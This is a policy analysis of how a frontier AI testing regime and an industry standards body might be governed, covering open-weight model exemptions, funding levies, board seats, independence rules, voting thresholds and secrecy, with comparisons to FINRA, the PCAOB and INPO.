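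Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. This is an argument against compulsory rules, but it doesn't explain why a voluntary programme should exclude open models, whose American developers could volunteer like anyone else. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the exemption will be harder to defend if open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones.

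The administration may have changed its mind within days. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described a reported plan to bring powerful open-weight models into the programme. It is unclear whether officials carried out the plan, because the government has not published the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview given to big companies. When officials set deadlines with the signatories of the White House accord on 3 December, the list CNA published did not mention open models.

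Government testers have continued to examine some of these models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, a month after the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports, so the pause evidently had exceptions.

### Who has to submit a model, and who pays

When one company trains and publishes a model, as with Kimi K3, that company can clearly be made responsible for testing it. Responsibility is less clear when a university gathers the data, a cloud company lends the chips and 200 volunteers write the code. In that case, it makes sense to choose the organisation that controls the final training run, because it holds the weights and can delay publication. If several organisations share control, they could name one of them before training starts. A volunteer who wrote a small part of the code shouldn't be responsible for a release, because they can't stop it.

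Modified copies are harder to test because there are so many. Uren notes that Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. The House committees warn that others can adapt and rename a model and build it into products without disclosing its origin. Nobody could test every copy, and doing so would usually be unnecessary. If the original test assumed an attacker with $5 million to spend, its result already covers a copy that a firm has spent $20,000 training to answer customers' emails.

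A new test makes sense when someone spends more on modifying the model than the original test assumed, or trains it for a dangerous skill. But spending alone is as poor a guide for modified models as training compute is for new ones. Whoever modifies the model could therefore run a few short tests on both versions and submit the new one for a full review only if it scores clearly higher. Criminals won't do this, so the original test has to account for the changes they might make.

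Foreign developers might not submit their models for testing. Hassabis would require models to pass before entering the American market, but this would mainly bind companies that host or sell a model, since anyone could still download it from abroad. Semafor considers a ban unenforceable and recommends preparing for a world in which powerful models are free and have no guardrails. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a translation of a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release.

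Three days is enough for automated benchmarks, but probably not for the kind of fine-tuning OpenAI did. A testing body could publish a warning within three days and a fuller assessment of modified versions some weeks later. Both would help banks and hospitals judge how urgently they need to repair their systems, though neither would stop the release.

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for testing. A fee for each model would be hard on open-weight developers, who may earn nothing from copies that run on other people's machines. If an ordinary review cost $1 million and the modification tests added $3 million, these developers would also pay four times as much as rivals with closed models. A foreign developer that never asked for a review would pay nothing. A levy on the revenue of large developers and of cloud companies that sell access to open-weight models could fund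 all of these tests.

### Whether testing duties favour large firms

Critics of pre-release testing fear that large companies will use it against smaller ones. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that government tests could help big developers "thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture". Campus Technology makes a related point about the White House framework, noting that the largest companies already have security teams and contacts in government.

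The concern is reasonable where review costs are fixed. A $4 million review adds 4% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to build, but 40% to the cost of one that took $10 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups and universities. But if the threshold for testing stays the same, the best open-weight models will soon cross it, including some from small developers.

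A small developer's model is no less dangerous than an equally capable model from a large developer, so exempting models from testing because of developer size or openness would leave a gap. The better way to help small developers is to make the duty to test inexpensive, with published rules, a quick first comparison and a levy in place of fees.

Exempting open models is also unfair to the developers of closed American models, who may have to wait up to 30 days for a review that their open rivals avoid. Five Democratic senators told the administration in August that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models could make Chinese alternatives look more predictable.

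The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give small firms better American models to build on. But a promised release date would put pressure on the evaluators to finish on time, and nobody could withdraw a model once it was published.

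## Who sits on the board that sets the tests

In Hassabis's plan, a standards body would decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, when to retire outdated test tasks and how much evidence is enough. Its board would include "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". He doesn't say how many seats each group would get, who would appoint the members or how many votes a decision would take. Badly chosen rules could let a few companies write tests that favor their own models and hold back their rivals'.

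### What the board decides

Five decisions would come up repeatedly:

| Decision | What independent experts add | What open-source representatives add |
|---|---|---|
| Where to draw the frontier line | Estimates of how many models a noisy score would misclassify | Knowledge of which small developers will reach the line next, and whether they could afford a review |
| Which tests to add and retire | Skill at spotting leaked, saturated or badly designed tasks | Experience of what users do to a model after downloading it |
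| Who may test | Judgement of whether a laboratory is competent | A defence of outside researchers, who can test published weights without anyone's permission |
| What counts as a pass | Error margins, and a view of both kinds of mistake | Knowledge of who relies on open models, and of which safeguards a downloaded copy can't have |
| What to publish | An interest in repeating the work | A case for public rules, since small developers often miss the private briefings |

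Company representatives know things that neither group does, such as what the next models can do and which harness gets the most out of them. But companies also gain or lose from each decision. Suppose the leading developers' models score 160 to 165 on a composite index, the line is at 158, and a smaller rival is about to release a model that scores 155. The leaders could make the rival wait up to 30 days for a review by moving the line to 154, with no added burden on themselves. There may be a good safety reason to move the line, but someone with no product to sell is better placed to judge that.

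Open-source representatives may also notice problems that developers of closed models overlook. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading American models couldn't distinguish the defenders from the attackers, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact*. Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. A board choosing a safety margin should hear about cases like this because they show what defenders lose when a useful model is unavailable.

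Both groups have interests at stake. An expert who runs a testing organisation benefits if few others qualify to test, and someone who publishes models benefits if the threshold for counting as a frontier model is high.

Hassabis also mentions a much larger power for the body, which could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce normally look like a cartel, so company representatives should not be able to make that decision alone.

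### FINRA, the PCAOB and INPO

Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join an association of this kind. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

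Two other American bodies make useful comparisons. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants.

| | Who holds the seats | Who pays | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Public governors, who must outnumber industry governors, and a chief executive | Brokerage firms | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
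| PCAOB | Five full-time members, exactly two of them accountants | Mainly listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | The SEC appoints the members and approves the rules and budget |
| INPO | Mostly executives of nuclear companies | Nuclear companies | A separate regulator inspects plants and can shut them |

FINRA's by-laws also divide the industry seats by firm size. Small firms elect three governors, mid-sized firms one and large firms three. An AI board could copy this to stop the largest developers from taking every industry seat.

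FINRA's record is mixed. It bars or suspends hundreds of brokers in a typical year, but in 2009 a committee of its own board reported that it had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites this assessment and argues that FINRA functions only because it can rely on nearly a century of securities law. An AI body would have no comparable set of laws to enforce.

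The testing body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which loses little fee income when it expels a firm. If four AI developers each paid a quarter of the testing body's budget, any of them could cause a crisis by leaving.

The SEC's role matters legally too. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body that kept a model off the American market might face a similar challenge. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a law professor's paper on this problem. The problem is less pressing while testing is voluntary, but Hassabis wants passing to become compulsory. A federal agency would then probably need to be able to hear an appeal within days.

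The PCAOB's board is more independent than FINRA's, but its inspection plans still leaked. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The audit firm KPMG later hired some of the PCAOB's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check, through those hires and a contact still at the PCAOB. KPMG then revised some of its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

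Those lists were much like held-out tests. A developer that hired someone from a testing body's staff could learn which servers its next model would face, however independent the board was. The body therefore needs rules on where its staff can work next, as well as rules for board members.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows why companies might police one another seriously. Nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about a careless rival. But INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own inspectors and can close a plant. The US has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

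### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The federal government considered a body closer to FINRA before the companies decided to go ahead alone. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which AI companies and Wall Street firms would have set safety standards together. Banks would be useful members because they would be among those harmed by a lax hacking test. But the details of the proposal come from unnamed sources, and a White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

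According to Stan, that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

On 13 September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the three companies' talks, two days before OpenAI publicly confirmed them. The authority's name and the more specific details come only from unnamed sources in The Information's later report. Many outlets repeated that report, but their coverage doesn't count as separate confirmation. Stan notes that TNW had not independently verified it.

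According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define what the laboratories' voluntary commitments mean in practice. Some of its planners want it to run tests itself because they think the government's testing centre lacks the resources. Its enforcement powers are unknown.

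For chief executive, the planners had reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, according to 李. The reports name no candidate to represent open source and don't specify who would have a vote.

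Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could be covered later if their models reach the threshold. If they are also not on the board, they will have no vote on the benchmarks that may eventually apply to them. The board's membership was still undecided in September.

The authority apparently had not launched by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, surveys the companies' latest calls for restraint and doesn't mention the authority. It finds no new laws or real enforcement. On 30 November, Dario Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory audits and a federal power to block models, arguing that only law can ensure that every company complies. One of the authority's three founders seems to doubt that a voluntary body would be enough.

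Washington could still revive the federal version. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

### Who counts as independent

"Independent" needs a definition that an outsider can check. For example:

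| | Possible rule for an independent member |
|---|---|
| Income | No pay, consulting fees or research grants from a frontier developer during the term or the two years before it |
| Employer's income | No more than 5% from frontier developers |
| Shares | None in frontier developers or their main suppliers and investors, except through broad index funds |
| Employment | No job at a frontier developer in the two years before the term or the year after it |
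| Nomination | By a scientific academy or another outside body, with no company able to choose or veto a candidate |

The exact numbers are debatable, but each rule covers a different conflict of interest. A professor might have no personal income from OpenAI while her laboratory gets 40% of its budget from the company. The rule on later jobs matters because a member who hopes to join Google next year has a reason to please it now.

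Shares may be the hardest problem, since many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them. If a former researcher owns $5 million of stock in a private developer, a decision that lowers the developer's value by 2% would cost her $100,000. A blind trust wouldn't help, because she would still know what was in it. She would have to sell, and she might have to wait until the company allows a sale.

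The rules clearly settle some real cases. As chair of Google DeepMind, Hassabis could hold only an industry seat. Christiano's place on the OpenAI foundation's board should also rule him out as an independent voter, although he could still advise. Barnes should not vote on who may test, even if she met every financial rule, because METR has tested models from several developers.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules leave fewer candidates for the board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. They propose stable careers for evaluators, scholarships in exchange for public service, and conflict rules that prevent people from using the job as a route to an AI laboratory. These measures would take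 years to produce board members, so a new board might at first require a shorter gap between a member's last industry job and joining the board, and lengthen it later.

Members' interests can also change after their appointment. Nguyen and colleagues report concern about this "composition drift" at FINRA, even though its public governors outnumber its industry governors. A member could qualify in January and accept a grant from a developer in June. Members should publish their interests every year and give up their seats if they no longer qualify.

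### Who can speak for open source

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that open source in the strict sense also requires access to things like the training data and the full method used to build the model. Companies often use the terms interchangeably, so "open-source representative" could easily be taken to include someone from a company that releases only open-weight models.

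OpenAI, Google and Meta could all claim an open-source seat if publishing weights were enough to qualify. OpenAI and Google signed the open letter Huang shared in July in support of open-weight models. But neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that have agreed to build and share security tools for open models.

The alliance isn't an obvious source of representatives either. Its members include Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, and SpaceX, which also owns a frontier developer. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference that the company was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new laws, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The Linux Foundation now runs the alliance and vets new members. A representative its members chose would probably know a lot about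 open models but might mainly defend the companies that profit from them.

Supporters of open models have said more about the limits they oppose than about who should represent them. The July letter warns against "premature restrictions" that could stifle competition. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mark Surman asks what meaningful openness requires, where the guardrails should be and who gets a say in setting them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of using safety as a pretext for forming a "cartel". The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but wants to know who writes them and whose interests they protect.

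Mozilla shows how hard independence is to find. It is a non-profit with a long record in open-source software, but for years most of its income has come from a search deal with Google. Under the 5% rule above, its staff could not hold an independent seat.

A workable definition of an open-source representative would be someone who maintains, studies or depends on openly released models or tools, and who does not work for a company with a model above the frontier line. Of two seats, one could go to someone who builds open models or tools and the other to someone who uses them, such as a hospital's security chief. The same rules on money could apply, with a higher limit on the employer's income so that it does not exclude every non-profit.

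A company that publishes weights would then count as industry. The board could reserve one of its industry seats for such companies, much as FINRA reserves seats for small firms. This would give Mistral or Meta a voice without letting either speak for volunteers and universities.

Maintainers of widely used projects could elect the open-source members, but the election would need to limit the votes from any one company's employees. Otherwise, a company that employed 400 of 1,000 eligible maintainers could probably pick the winner.

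### Counting votes on a nine-seat board

Suppose a board has four industry members, three independent experts and two open-source representatives. The number of votes needed to pass a decision determines what each side can do alone:

| Votes needed | The four industry members | The other five members |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Need one more vote to pass anything, and cannot block the others if they are united | Can act alone if they all agree |
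| Six | Need two more votes to pass anything, but can block everything | Need one industry vote to pass anything |

The five-vote rule seems better for independence because it gives industry no veto, but it also lets industry win by persuading one other member. If each of the five other members has a 10% chance of siding with industry, independently of the rest, industry gets the vote it needs 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Under the six-vote rule, it needs two of the five, which happens about 8% of the time. The six-vote rule therefore makes bad new rules harder to pass, but it also lets industry block good ones.

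The definition of an open-source representative can matter more than either threshold. If both open-source members work for frontier developers that publish some weights, they and the industry members together have six votes, enough to pass anything under either threshold.

Adding outside members helps with both problems. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public interest organisations. One seat for each would bring the board to eleven members, with six votes needed for a simple majority. The seven members from outside industry could then act even if one of them disagreed, and industry would need to persuade two of the seven. If each had the same 10% chance of being persuaded, industry would succeed about 15% of the time.

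The outcome of a failed vote also matters. If replacing a saturated test takes six of nine votes, industry members can keep the old test by withholding theirs. The board could instead let the staff's quarterly update take effect unless six members reject it, in which case industry members would need two allies to stop it. This would give the staff a lot of power, so major changes to the method should still need a vote in favour.

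The board should set the rules before it knows which models they will affect, and people with no vote on the rules should judge individual models. If the board voted on individual models, company members would be judging either their own product or a rival's. Recusal would not fully solve this problem. If one industry member stepped aside and a decision still required six votes, any three of the remaining eight members could block it.

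### Funding and barriers to rivals

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because testing needs expensive staff and computing. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave a harsh rating risked losing the customer to a more lenient competitor.

A compulsory levy paid to a single body would prevent developers from taking their money to an easier tester. If the levy were voluntary, an unhappy developer could stop paying. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including those the developer uses only internally, so that companies could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

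They would also divide the money by purpose. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", which is affordable because writing specifications takes far less computing than running tests. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. But whoever controls those tools can influence who passes, since two test harnesses gave Astra scores 36 points apart. Major changes to the tools should therefore need the board's approval, even if companies pay for them.

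Clean funding wouldn't remove the suspicion that large companies want rules their rivals can't afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" and says their fixed costs don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Exempting models below the frontier and charging a levy based on revenue would ease this problem, but neither would help if the leading companies could lower the frontier threshold whenever a competitor approached it. A board could require two of the three independent experts to agree before it lowers the threshold.

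The strongest criticism is that better board rules can't make up for missing law. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory bodies could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole. This criticism applies much more strongly to the companies' planned authority than to Hassabis's original proposal, which included federal oversight and eventually a legal duty to pass the tests. Without that oversight or duty, a developer that disliked a result could leave the authority and release its model anyway.

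### Secrecy on a mixed board

Board members can't judge a test they aren't allowed to see. If the hacking tests were classified and only the four industry members and one expert had security clearance, industry would have four of the five informed votes, whatever the formal rules said. The government should clear roughly the same proportion of members from each group, or leave classified details to a smaller panel with the same balance as the board.

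Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, propose that a small security-cleared group within the intelligence agencies tell the testers about real threats without writing the tests. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would stay classified. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to settle these rules before its first classified finding, warning that secrecy tends to spread if nobody defines its limits at the start.

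Secrecy can also have a time limit. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential for a year, then publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problems. A testing body could do the same with weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, as long as publication would not help attackers. The prospect of publication would give the developer a reason to fix them.

### Separating the setters from the testers

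If the same people write a test, run it and announce the verdict, nobody else may notice their mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants federally funded research centres to assess the NSA's cyber tests. Centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory don't depend on the developers' money, because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

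This would be a clear improvement, but the centres would not be fully independent. The Defense Department sponsors them, and the NSA is part of that department, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a test was faulty. Publishing the number of disagreements and how the agencies resolved them would help, even if the details stayed secret.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an institution like RAND, which can do classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology as evaluators, and having them coordinate testers in governments, universities and non-profits. They admit that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. They also think the science is too immature to certify a model based on one benchmark at one moment. They would instead certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, and would describe early results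 as provisional.

Separating test writers from assessors has a practical drawback, because writers who never run a test are slow to learn what is wrong with it. Assessors should be able to report an unsolvable task or a faulty grading program immediately, and the writers should have to reply within days. But assessors should not be able to change the pass mark, because they would then be setting the standard as well.

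The companies' planned authority could follow the same principle by writing the tests and leaving accredited evaluators to run them. Illinois will in any case require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic goes further and gives a court the power to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers and their models. Only the department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured.

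The bill separates the roles well, but developers would still pay the evaluators who check them, and critics doubt that the government would meet such a high standard. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. The next draft could keep the judge but have a common fund pay the evaluators and a public body assign them to developers.
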